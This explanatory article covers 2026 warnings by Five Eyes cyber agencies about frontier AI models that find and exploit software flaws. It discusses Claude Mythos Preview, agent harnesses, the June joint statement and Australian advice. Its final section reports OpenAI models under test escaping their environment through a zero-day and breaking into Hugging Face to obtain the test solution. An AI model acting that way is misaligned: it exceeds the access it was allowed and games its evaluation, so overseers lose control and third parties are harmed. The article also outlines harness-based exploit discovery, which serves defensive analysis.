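# Public warnings by national cyber agencies about the capabilities of powerful AI systems

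## The agencies, the AI models and the bodies that test them

A national cyber agency is the part of a government that helps protect the country's computers and networks. It publishes security advice, monitors threats and helps organisations recover from break-ins. In 2026 the cyber agencies of Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and other countries began warning the public about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They say the newest models can find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, and that leaders of companies and public bodies should act within months.

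Companies build the models, and the agencies do not. The companies also test them, as does a British government institute that is not a cyber agency.

### The agencies

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies signed a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026).

| Country | Agency | Parent body | Parent's main business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Signals intelligence |
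| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) | Signals intelligence |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment | Signals intelligence |
| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre | Government Communications Security Bureau | Signals intelligence |
| United States | Cybersecurity Directorate | National Security Agency (NSA) | Signals intelligence |
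| United States | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Domestic security |

Signals intelligence means collecting foreign intelligence by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. Five of the six offices that advise organisations such as hospitals to update their software are therefore part of agencies that spy on foreign governments. ASD also carries out offensive cyber operations.

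The Intelligence Services Act 2001 sets out the functions of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a statutory agency. ASD lists seven in *Who we are*, including collecting foreign signals intelligence, supporting military operations, and giving cyber security advice and assistance to governments, businesses and individuals. Public warnings fall under the advice function. ASD reports to the Minister for Defence, and a cabinet committee sets its priorities. An Inspector-General oversees everything it does, and a parliamentary committee watches its spending and administration, according to *ASD's purpose*.

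A royal commission in the 1970s proposed that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) look after the government's computer security. In January 2010 the agency opened a Cyber Security Operations Centre, which became the Australian Cyber Security Centre in November 2014, according to its *ASD and cyber* (2022). Abigail Bradshaw, who became ASD's Director-General in September 2024, previously ran the centre. Stephanie Crowe, who signed the June statement, runs it now.

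Britain, Canada and New Zealand have much the same arrangement. The British government formed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2016 from parts of GCHQ and MI5, the domestic security service. In *What we do at the NCSC*, the centre describes its work as guidance for businesses and citizens and help when an attack happens. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security opened in 2018. It also defends the federal government's networks and runs a public awareness campaign, according to its *About the Cyber Centre*. New Zealand's centre dates from 2011 and at first served only organisations of national significance. In July 2024 it absorbed the country's computer emergency response team, which had belonged to the business ministry, and so began serving small firms and individuals as well. The centre gives this history in *Mō mātou Who we are*.

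The United States divides this work between the NSA and CISA. The NSA is part of the Department of War, and its Cybersecurity Directorate protects national security systems and the companies that supply the military, according to the NSA's *FAQ* (2019). CISA is a civilian agency that Congress set up inside the Department of Homeland Security through *Public Law 115-278* (2018). It describes itself as the national coordinator for critical infrastructure, the physical and computer systems that Americans rely on.

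"Five Eyes" is the everyday name for the intelligence alliance of these five countries, which began with a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States to share signals intelligence. Britain then sponsored Canada, Australia and New Zealand to join, and Australia formally accepted in 1956. The governments kept the agreement secret from the public until 2005, according to the Australian Signals Directorate in *Intelligence partnerships* (2022). The directorate names only the NSA as the American member, so CISA is not strictly part of the alliance. The group that signed in June 2026 is a looser one, made up of the cyber arms of the five signals agencies and CISA.

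### Who tests the models

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop frontier AI models. The developer tests each model before release, usually with its own staff and test sets, and publishes some of the results. Nobody knows the model better or can run more tests on it. But the developer also sells the model, and when it says the model is dangerously good at something, it is also promoting the model's abilities.

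The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the main government body outside the United States that tests these models. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its job is to inform governments about the risks of advanced AI, according to its *About* page. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025, when it put more weight on security, as techUK noted in *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). A Bloomberg story, carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, called it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models.

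AISI and the NCSC work together and have published jointly on how defenders can use AI, but they answer to different departments and have different roles. AISI measures what AI models can do and does not run the national response to cyber attacks. When its researchers finished testing one model in April 2026, they referred readers to their "colleagues" at the NCSC for security advice.

AISI also cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. That goodwill can depend on the US government. In September 2026 news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was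 testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### From a flaw to an attack

A medical clinic might let patients see their records online. After logging in, each patient sees a page whose address ends in their patient number, such as 4071. The programmer made the site check that visitors are logged in, but forgot to make it check that the number is theirs. Anyone with an account can type 4072 instead and read a stranger's record.

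The forgotten check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. It may cause no harm for ten years. Then somebody notices it and writes a short program that tries every number from 1 to 9999 and saves whatever comes back. That program is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The company that wrote the booking software can fix the flaw with a patch, an update that adds the missing check.

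Until the company produces a patch, the flaw is a zero-day, and the clinic can do little except switch the page off or watch it closely. (Anthropic uses the term for flaws that the software's developers did not know about, which are usually the same flaws.) Once the patch is out, security researchers call the flaw an N-day. It is now public, but many clinics have not yet installed the update. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software, spot the added check, and search for clinics that still run the old version.

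How much harm the flaw does therefore depends on how quickly an attacker can build an exploit and how quickly others can write and install the patch. Narayan has said that a central monitoring service cut the British government's time for fixing identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* in Infosecurity Magazine. If an attacker needs two weeks to turn a newly published flaw into a working exploit, an office that fixes it in eight days is safe, while one that takes 50 days is exposed for about five weeks. If the attacker needs only one day, the faster office is exposed for a week and the slower one for seven weeks.

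This is why the agencies care so much about AI that can write exploits. In its introduction to the *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of vulnerabilities and their exploitation. Some organisations can't just respond faster, and the agencies single out operational systems with long update cycles in the joint statement.

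### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

An announcement by Anthropic on 7 April set off the warnings of 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) presented a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said it did not plan to make generally available because the model was too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Under a scheme also called Project Glasswing, the company instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The scheme was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws in their own software before models of similar ability became widely available.

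On 6 October, after about six months, Anthropic replaced the closed list with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for. It moved the Glasswing members into one of these tiers.

Anthropic's central claim in April was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. The company's researchers explained the method the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They ran the model as an AI agent, connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions with little human direction. The software around the model, called a harness, was simple. It put the program under test in an isolated container, had the model rank the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and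 assigned a separate copy of the model to each file, starting with the highest-ranked. The instruction was essentially one paragraph asking for a vulnerability. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and wrote a report. A final copy then judged whether the bug was real and mattered. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000.

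Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in May, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, that the company's chief concern had been the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and join those into complete attacks, more than its ability to find flaws. In the April post, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, using vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox and Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

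In April, people outside the company could confirm at least a few individual bugs. Anthropic described three in its announcement and said that the maintainers had patched them all. All three programs are open source, so anyone can read the fixes. The bugs differ more in severity than the announcement suggests. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD let an attacker crash a machine remotely, but not take it over. Carlini and colleagues said the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, was not critical and would be hard to exploit. Only the third, a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel, gave an attacker full control, and it required an ordinary user account to start from. The researchers also described more serious findings, including an exploit that gives an outsider with no account complete control of a FreeBSD file server.

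More than 99% of the thousands of vulnerabilities Anthropic reported had no patch yet, so it could not responsibly publish the details, and the researchers conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which will let others check later that Anthropic had them in April. The model assigned the severity ratings. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. To estimate that there were over a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity, the researchers assumed that the other ratings would hold up equally well. That may be right, but Anthropic sends the bugs it rates most severe to the reviewers first, so the 198 may not be representative of the rest.

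Outside commentators mostly presented Anthropic's account of the model as a claim rather than established fact. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), supported the restricted release on the day it was announced, but attributed the claims about the model's strength to Anthropic. Later that month, Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, wrote of gaps the model had "allegedly" identified. AISI published the first independent government test after the announcement and found a clear improvement over earlier models, but it tested attacks on simulated targets and did not audit Anthropic's count of real flaws. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre was less careful in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, which attributed the claim that the model could write exploits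 to Anthropic but stated as fact that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

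## What a public warning claims: the Five Eyes statement of June 2026

The heads of six agencies addressed the statement of 22 June 2026 to leaders in general and called it a "call to action". It was neither a notification nor a technical alert. An agency sends a notification privately, for example to tell a clinic that its server is sending patient records to a computer that criminals control. If the agency learns that criminals are attacking every clinic with the same booking software, it publishes a technical alert that names the product.

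| Kind of statement | Audience | Evidence the agency shows | Action it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | One organisation, in private | Suspected malicious activity or a flaw on that organisation's own systems | Investigate and fix it now |
| Technical alert | Technical staff who run a certain product | The product, the flaw, the signs of a break-in | Install a patch, search the logs |
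| Guidance | People who run or oversee a type of system | Reasons and experience, seldom new facts | Adopt or review a set of measures |
| Intelligence assessment | Policymakers, and the public if the agency publishes it | Judgements, and the kinds of source behind them | None directly |
| Call to action | Leaders of companies and public bodies | Little or none | Give security more attention, authority and money |

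A public warning is a statement to the public that a danger exists or is growing. Alerts, assessments and calls to action can be public warnings, but notifications can't, because they are private.

Agencies often publish several kinds of document within a few weeks. In May, New Zealand's NCSC posted a notice on its news page, *Ngā pūrongo kōrero News*, about a data breach at Canvas, an online learning platform. It added a report on incidents on 22 June, the call to action a day later, and guidance on suppliers in August. The incident report, *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026), counts three "highly significant" incidents that the centre responded to between January and March, the first of that severity since the 2021/22 financial year. Readers cannot see most of the evidence behind an assessment, but the agency at least describes it. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from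 now to 2027*, the British NCSC says its assessors combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic material and open sources.

Most of this is advice that companies may ignore. Australian government agencies, however, must follow ASD's Information Security Manual, which ASD updated before the joint statement came out, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*.

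### Capability, threat, risk and advice

An agency can make four different claims in a warning, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

A capability claim is about what a system can do, for instance that this AI model can find the missing check in the clinic's booking page and write the program that downloads the records. A laboratory can test such a claim. A threat claim is about who would cause harm and with what means, for instance that a gang which extorts clinics has such a model and is using it. Evidence for this has to come from intelligence work or the traces of an actual attack. A risk claim is about how likely and how bad the harm is for a given organisation. A clinic that never put its records online runs little risk from this attack, however capable the model and however motivated the gang. Advice recommends an action and implies a further claim, that the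 measure works and is worth the money and effort.

It is easy to slide from "a model can do this" to "criminals will do this", and then to "this will happen to you".

### The text, passage by passage

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies began their three-page statement by claiming that AI is rapidly transforming cyber risk. They wrote that AI "will help us improve cyber defence over time" but that it "accelerates" threats. Taken literally, this means that attackers benefit before defenders do. The agencies probably did not intend so sharp a distinction, because they wrote later on the same page that AI already offers powerful tools for defence.

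The agencies' main forecast is that frontier AI models are "anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and will therefore fundamentally change both attack and defence. They wrote that "The timeline is not years, it is months." They did not say who anticipates this, or which industry and which expectations they meant.

After the forecast, the agencies advised leaders to assess their risk, put basic security practices first, give their security chiefs authority and resources, and keep up as guidance changes. They warned that organisations that don't will face "growing operational and strategic disadvantage". This is a claim about risk, phrased in business language, and it applies to every organisation alike.

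The agencies wrote in the present tense that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors, makes attacks faster and more complex, and shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. On the second page they wrote that "Adversaries are already using AI to move faster and more effectively." These threat claims should be the easiest in the document to support, since they concern things that have already happened and that the agencies are responsible for monitoring, but the agencies gave no example.

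The "Core principles" section mixes advice with prediction. The agencies advise suppliers to build security into products from the start, and organisations to have several layers of protection so that one failure does not expose everything. They predict that new vulnerabilities, including zero-days, will emerge "as AI systems evolve". This could mean flaws in the AI systems themselves or flaws in other software that AI will find, and the two call for different precautions. The agencies also predict that "breaches will occur", which is the safest forecast in the text because breaches occurred every year before frontier AI models existed.

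Five practical actions fill most of the second page:

1. Cut unnecessary access and connections to the internet.
2. Install patches faster.
3. Deal with legacy systems, old technology that no longer receives patches.
4. Restrict who can log in to critical systems, and check their identity properly.
5. Rehearse the response to a break-in.

The agencies wrote that these actions "are not new", and Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, noted that experts have said the same for decades. Satter (2026), writing for Reuters in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk*, called the statement "light on details". For example, the statement does not specify how much faster organisations should patch. Yet Satter reported that CISA, one of the signatories, had just cut the time that US government officials have to deal with serious vulnerabilities to three days,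 citing AI as the reason.

The agencies also want defenders to use AI to find flaws earlier, watch for unusual behaviour and respond faster, but they add that success will not come from having the most tools. Digital Watch's *New Zealand’s NCSC warns frontier AI could amplify cybersecurity risks* reports that New Zealand's NCSC went further in separate advice to government bodies, saying that nobody needs access to the most advanced models to become more resilient.

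The three-page statement does not name an AI model or company, and it includes no test results, incidents or probabilities. At least one of the agencies had more specific things to say and kept them out of the joint text. New Zealand's guidance names Claude Mythos Preview. According to B2B News (2026), Catriona Robinson, who signed for New Zealand, told the broadcaster RNZ that models like Mythos had changed the threat landscape, and her centre had access to the model through Project Glasswing. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action on AI Preparedness* (2026), her agency's release about the statement, begins by saying that frontier AI can find and exploit vulnerabilities at "unprecedented speed and scale", a claim that is not in the joint text.

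### "The timeline is not years, it is months"

The timeline for what? At least five answers are possible:

- AI companies will build models that exceed expectations.
- Those models will become available to the public.
- Hostile actors will be attacking with them.
- Attack and defence will both have changed fundamentally.
- Organisations will have run out of time to prepare.

The sentence before it is about models that exceed expectations and so transform attack and defence. "The timeline" would therefore ordinarily mean the time until models do that, which includes their arrival and the change they bring, but not public release or hostile use. Reading it as the time left to prepare is also natural, because the title ends "why leaders must act now", but that turns a forecast into a deadline and leaves unclear what happens when the deadline passes.

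On the last page, the agencies used the same contrast to describe how quickly assumptions age, writing that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years." This describes a rate of change and gives no date for any event. A security manager who assumed in January that attackers need two weeks to build an exploit should check that assumption again by summer, and again the following winter. That could be good advice for a decade even if no particular event were approaching. Because the agencies wrote "can," a single assumption that became outdated within a year is enough to make the sentence true.

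ASD's summary of the statement on its website kept the line about outdated assumptions but left out the one about the timeline. New Zealand's release also omits the timeline, though it quotes other passages at length. The staff who wrote these summaries may have thought the timeline was too strong a claim, or they may just have been short of space.

### How the press filled the gap

News outlets gave different accounts of what would happen within months. The Guardian's was the most dramatic, saying that models capable of "taking down governments and businesses" were only months away, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber ops in months*. Regan's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, for CNN, described attacks that could overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses. Axios' *Behind the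 Curtain* (2026) described AI "capable of crippling governments".

The agencies did not write any of this. The word "government" appears in the statement only in the names of two agencies beneath the signatures. The worst outcome they mention is that a breach at an unprepared organisation could grow into "major operational and financial crises".

Other outlets changed the claim less dramatically. The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* (2026) reported that dangerous models were "months away" from public availability, a quotation that does not appear in the statement. TechRadar's *'Act now'* described models "specialized for cyber attacks", but the frontier AI models in the statement are general-purpose. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*, an AFP story, described the models as outsmarting "prevailing cybersecurity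 know-how". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* reported that AI might be used for attacks within months, but also quoted the agencies' sentence that adversaries are already using it. Nairametrics' *Five Eyes alliance warn AI is rapidly accelerating global cyber threats* (2026) presented the months as the time organisations have to prepare.

Some coverage was careful. Satter and Cybersecurity Dive quoted the sentence without comment. The law firm Mishcon de Reya told its clients in *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) that advanced AI was likely to raise cyber risk over the coming months, which is about the strongest claim the text supports.

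The statement's timing probably encouraged the stronger versions. Earlier in June, the US government had barred foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone. Most reporters mentioned this alongside the statement. Unnamed officials also told Axios that the rapid progress of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency, a reason the signatories did not give in public.

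The press version then spread further than the statement itself. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded the statement as a hazard under the title *Five Eyes Agencies Warn of Imminent AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026). The entry refers to "catastrophic cyberattacks", deepfakes and misinformation campaigns, none of which are in the statement. The OECD labels the entry as AI-generated and not its official view.

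Even the statement's critics were disputing the headlines about it. Steven Swift, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told ClearanceJobs, a site for people with American security clearances, that the warning was "fear-mongering". He said attackers already "take down governments and businesses" with existing tools, and an AI agent just runs the same attack differently. The phrase he objected to came from the press coverage, and his own view, that AI can do this now rather than in some months' time, is close to what the agencies wrote in the present tense. John Strand, who spent 15 years in the Five Eyes intelligence community and now owns a security company, told the same site that people underestimate how quickly AI can move through an entire attack.

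### What a reader could check afterwards

To test a forecast, a reader needs to know what is supposed to happen, by when, and how likely the forecaster thinks it is. Of these, the June sentence gives only a rough timeframe. "Months" excludes "years", so the period is presumably shorter than two years, but it could be three months or eighteen.

The statement's other claims are even harder to check. Testing whether models had exceeded industry expectations would require a record of those expectations, such as a survey of security firms from June 2026, and the agencies cited none. Whether AI has "fundamentally" transformed attack and defence is a matter of opinion unless someone first defines how much change counts as fundamental. The agencies also didn't describe the kind of attack they expected, so incident reports can't settle their prediction about hostile use.

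Robinson came closer to a testable claim in New Zealand's release when she said organisations should prepare for a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents. Her agency publishes incident counts, so readers can check whether incidents rise, although a rise would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

The six agencies could have made a testable prediction in one sentence, such as "By June 2027 at least one of us will probably have reported an attack in which criminals used an AI model to find a zero-day." This prediction includes an event, a date, a likelihood and who would report it.

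### The argument behind the warning

The agencies did not set out their reasoning, but a warning of this kind makes sense only as part of an argument roughly like this:

1. In tests, frontier AI models can find vulnerabilities and exploit them.
2. They can do the same on real systems.
3. Hostile actors will have models this capable within months.
4. Known security measures reduce the harm.
5. A public warning gets leaders to take those measures.

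Therefore the agencies should warn the public now, and leaders should act now.

In the June text, the agencies asserted the fourth premise outright when they wrote that success "will come from getting the basics right". They may also have asserted the third, depending on how one reads the timeline. They wrote nothing about tests. Their claim that adversaries already use AI to move "faster and more effectively" gives some support to the premise about real systems, but it may mean only that adversaries write better phishing emails. By publishing the warning, the agencies assumed that it would have an effect.

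Even if each of the five premises is likely to be true, all five together may not be. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the combined probability would be only about 33% (0.8⁵). The premises aren't really independent, since a model that does very well in tests is also more likely to succeed on real systems, so the combined probability would be higher.

But leaders don't need to be sure of all five premises. Restricting access and installing patches also protect an organisation against ordinary criminals, and would be worth doing even if AI couldn't write exploits. The three premises about AI are mostly reasons to act quickly. Swift, despite his irritation, made a similar point to ClearanceJobs. He said security staff have asked for these measures for years, and "that's a win" if the mention of AI finally persuades their bosses.

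The premise about known measures is different, because the argument is weaker if that premise is false. If patching and access controls do little against an attacker with a frontier model, the advice becomes less useful as the models become more dangerous. Cyber Daily's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* (2026) reported one expert's view that this is a problem "we cannot patch our way out of". Kristen Santora, of the technology company Invi Grid, told ClearanceJobs that leaders who look outward for attackers may neglect the AI systems they have already installed in their own organisations.

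### A short statement without evidence

There is a good case for writing the statement as the agencies did. Its audience was boards and chief executives, who can't judge an exploit and don't need to. They have to decide whether to spend more on security this year, and they can learn something from who signed. *AI is shrinking the cyber defence window* (Sharp, 2026), written for New Zealand's Institute of Directors, called the sign-off by the heads of these agencies rare.

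The agencies also had reasons to leave evidence out. Some of it is presumably secret, and details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Naming Anthropic would have advertised its product and drawn the agencies into its dispute with the US government. Naming the company would also soon have dated the statement. Olivia Shen, of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, told CNN that someone else could produce the next highly capable model. People who want detail can find it in the agencies' guidance. When Information Age asked ASD how companies should adopt AI, a spokesperson pointed to advice already on the website.

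Some organisations need many months to replace a legacy system. If the agencies had waited until they could publish proof, the warning would have reached those organisations too late. A premature warning would only have led them to do some work they ought to have done anyway.

All this justifies leaving out the evidence, but not making a forecast that nobody can test. An agency can keep its sources secret and still say what it expects, by what date and how confident it is. British assessors already include terms of probability in their published judgements. Without such details, nobody can show whether the agencies were right, and a board has no record by which to judge how seriously to take the next warning.

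The vagueness also makes the warning harder to act on now. The agencies asked leaders to reassess "long-standing trade-offs". A hospital that installs every patch within three days will sometimes break a system that doctors are using, but waiting a month to test each patch leaves a known hole open. Which is more dangerous depends on what tools attackers will have and how soon, and the only guidance the agencies gave on this was the word "months".

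## How the Australian Signals Directorate's message changed during 2026

ASD signed the Five Eyes statement in June, but it also published its own advice about frontier AI models from April to the end of October. Nearly all of these publications are dated, so a reader can compare what ASD told Australians at each point with what people outside the AI companies could have known by then.

| Date in 2026 | Trigger | Evidence ASD cited | What was new |
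| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own account | Install patches every day |
| 30 April | First independent test, further models | AISI, Mozilla, unnamed researchers | The basics are necessary but not enough |
| Probably June | More harnesses come out | A public benchmark, company announcements | A good harness can make up for a weaker model |
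| 24 July | Models under test at OpenAI reach Hugging Face | The OpenAI test | AI agents may act outside their task |
| 5 August | No single event | None | Directors should question management |
| 27 October | Annual report | Incident counts, case studies | Organisations "must embrace AI" |

### April: Anthropic's account, then the first tests

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published its first note two days after Anthropic's announcement. No outsider had yet published a test of Claude Mythos Preview, so ASD relied on the company for details and wrote "According to Anthropic" before describing flaws that had survived decades of human review. ASD's own claim was broader and easier to defend. It said that with each generation of models, finding and exploiting a flaw takes less money, effort and expertise. ASD called this "not unexpected" and recalled OpenAI's December 2025 warning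 that coming models would pose a high cyber risk, so both of its sources for the danger were companies that sell the models.

ASD advised organisations to "continue to focus on good security practices", meaning those in its existing Information Security Manual and Essential Eight. The Essential Eight is a list of basic measures such as patching, backups and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). One item demanded much more change than the word "continue" suggests. Under the heading "Patch everyday", ASD asked organisations to install updates as quickly as possible, to rethink how long they test updates first, and to consider installing all of them, however minor the flaw.

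Minor flaws matter because an attacker can combine them. Suppose one flaw in a small clinic's booking site reveals its doctors' usernames, and another lets a visitor guess passwords as often as they like. Neither is serious by itself, and a busy administrator might leave both for next month, but together they let a stranger log in as a doctor. ASD added that the people who rate flaws for severity may fall behind when AI finds so many. The clinic probably has nobody who can install patches daily. ASD suggested that organisations consider cloud services, where the provider does the patching.

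The advice on using AI was mainly for organisations that write software. ASD said they should consider how frontier models could strengthen their code before release.

Three weeks later the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published an update, because "a clearer picture" had emerged of what the models could and could not do. The agency could now cite an independent test by AISI, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in some runs. It also repeated AISI's caution that the network had no active defenders or alarms.

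ASD's second piece of evidence was a count from Mozilla, which had fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview in a single release of Firefox. This is better evidence than Anthropic's estimate of thousands, because Mozilla had to confirm and repair each flaw. Mozilla also said that the flaws were of familiar kinds and that the model found them faster and in greater numbers. ASD took this as support for its view that AI speeds up attacks without introducing new techniques. But Mozilla's results show how well a model finds flaws in one browser's source code, which is weak evidence of what an attacker with the same model would do after breaking into a network.

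ASD relied most on its third piece of evidence, which was the thinnest. ASD wrote that researchers had used inexpensive open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's techniques for finding flaws. It named neither the researchers nor the models. It concluded from these results and the falling cost of running models that it was "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors would lag many months behind the frontier.

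In that conclusion, ASD told defenders not to count on a delay before criminals caught up, though it did not claim that they already had. It conceded that running a frontier-level system was still too expensive for most individuals. A board can act on this advice by planning as though attackers already have such a model. The line about "months" that ASD signed in June gives a board less to act on.

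### More than the fundamentals?

On 30 April ASD also changed its advice. It still called strong fundamentals an important foundation, but wrote that the new age of AI would require "more than getting the fundamentals right". It said organisations also had to consider using AI to find and fix their own weaknesses, and some would have to change how they work. ASD wrote that this "cannot be left to cyber defenders alone", the first sign that it wanted to reach the people who control budgets.

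In its update, ASD wrote that developments since 9 April "confirm the advice" in its first note. The new evidence did confirm much of what ASD had said about the models. But the advice was no better supported than before, because nobody had checked in those three weeks whether organisations that patched every day suffered fewer break-ins than others. ASD also wrote that "accumulating evidence" shows that organisations with mature security remain much more resilient, but it did not cite any of that evidence.

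ASD's message did not change in a consistent direction after April. In June it signed the joint statement, which said that success would come from getting the basics right. This can be read as consistent with the April update, since the joint statement also recommends using AI for defence, but a manager who had read both could reasonably wonder whether the basics were enough.

In *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*, written after the June statement, Toby Murray gave a clearer answer than either text. Murray, who researches secure software at the University of Melbourne, said that AI tools are useful to defenders but that organisations should invest in the basics first. He compared buying AI without them to posting "a robot guard dog to defend an unlocked door". An organisation first has to know which systems it owns, which of them face the internet and how quickly it can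 test and install a patch. If it can't install the patches it already has, an AI tool that finds another hundred flaws will mostly add to its backlog of unpatched flaws.

ASD seems to have adopted the same order by August, when it told company boards to treat AI for defence as a medium-term priority, after patching, legacy systems and access controls. In October, ASD moved it back to the top, including it in the first of the annual report's key actions. So over six months, ASD recommended AI for defence first mainly to software developers, then to organisations in general, then as a medium-term priority, and finally as something organisations "must embrace". This is partly because the audiences differed, but ASD never explained how the recommendations fit together.

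ASD's advice on patching also changed, though more quietly. "Patch everyday" became "patch systems promptly" on 30 April. In August, ASD told boards that management should apply patches "within defined risk-based timeframes", or automatically where an update is unlikely to disrupt anything, and should set the timeframes for fixing flaws according to severity and exposure. This is nearly the opposite of the earlier advice to consider every patch regardless of severity. The later advice may well be better, since untested updates sometimes break things, but administrators who reorganised their work around the 9 April note would want to know whether ASD had changed its mind.

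### Harnesses

ASD's next publication (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) was about harnesses, the software around a model. It probably came out in June, since it mentions Microsoft's June patches and refers to the "weeks" since the previous update.

ASD claimed that a well-built harness can matter as much as the model inside it, and that a mid-tier model in a good harness can match a top-tier model. It pointed to results on CyberGym, a public test in which AI agents try to reproduce known flaws in open-source software, but gave no scores. For example, a model that is right about one suspected flaw in ten would produce mostly false alarms if used alone. A harness can have the model examine every file, have a second copy argue against each finding, and then run the program to see whether the flaw is real. This would remove most of the false alarms without changing the model. Microsoft's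 MDASH, the first example on ASD's list, works this way, using more than 100 specialised agents to find flaws, debate them and try to prove they are real.

Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations, and ASD now told everyone else that they could defend themselves effectively without it. But ASD also acknowledged that a harness that finds and patches flaws can find and exploit them too, so cheaper tools also help opportunistic criminals. If ASD is right about harnesses, keeping the best models away from attackers delays them less than it appears to. ASD wrote that the defenders' advantage depends on their adopting these tools at least as quickly as attackers do, and on having enough people to check and fix the flaws the tools find.

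The evidence in this note came largely from companies with something to gain. ASD listed five harnesses, made by Microsoft, Anthropic, Cisco, OpenAI and the security firm Hadrian, and thanked the first four and the Commonwealth Bank for their consultation. It also noted OpenAI's partnership with Australia to supply verified defenders with advanced tools. ASD deserves credit for disclosing these ties, and three of the five harnesses are open source, so the note is not simply promotion. But its treatment of Microsoft could mislead. ASD reported the company's claim that MDASH had helped it find flaws in Windows, then added that Microsoft's June release contained 206 patches, the most it had ever published at once. ASD did not say how many of the 206 flaws MDASH had found, though putting the two statements together makes it natural to assume that MDASH explains the record.

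ASD wrote that its advice remained "largely unchanged". It also dated its previous update 8 May, but the update with that content is dated 30 April. The error is small but awkward, because the main strength of the series is that readers can follow it by date.

### July: when the danger is the organisation's own agent

Until July, ASD wrote mainly about attackers who use AI against an organisation from outside. That changed after an incident at OpenAI. During a test of their hacking ability, a group of the company's models used a zero-day vulnerability to escape their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to get the solution to the test. Nobody had asked the models to break into another company.

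The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a note about this on 24 July. It stressed that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict risky cyber activity, so the test did "not reflect normal deployment conditions". This caveat is fair to OpenAI and useful to businesses that wonder whether their ordinary AI assistants will start breaking into other companies. It is less reassuring about criminals, who can choose a model without safeguards or try to bypass the safeguards on one that has them. Twelve days later, ASD told company directors that malicious actors were exploiting weaknesses in such safeguards.

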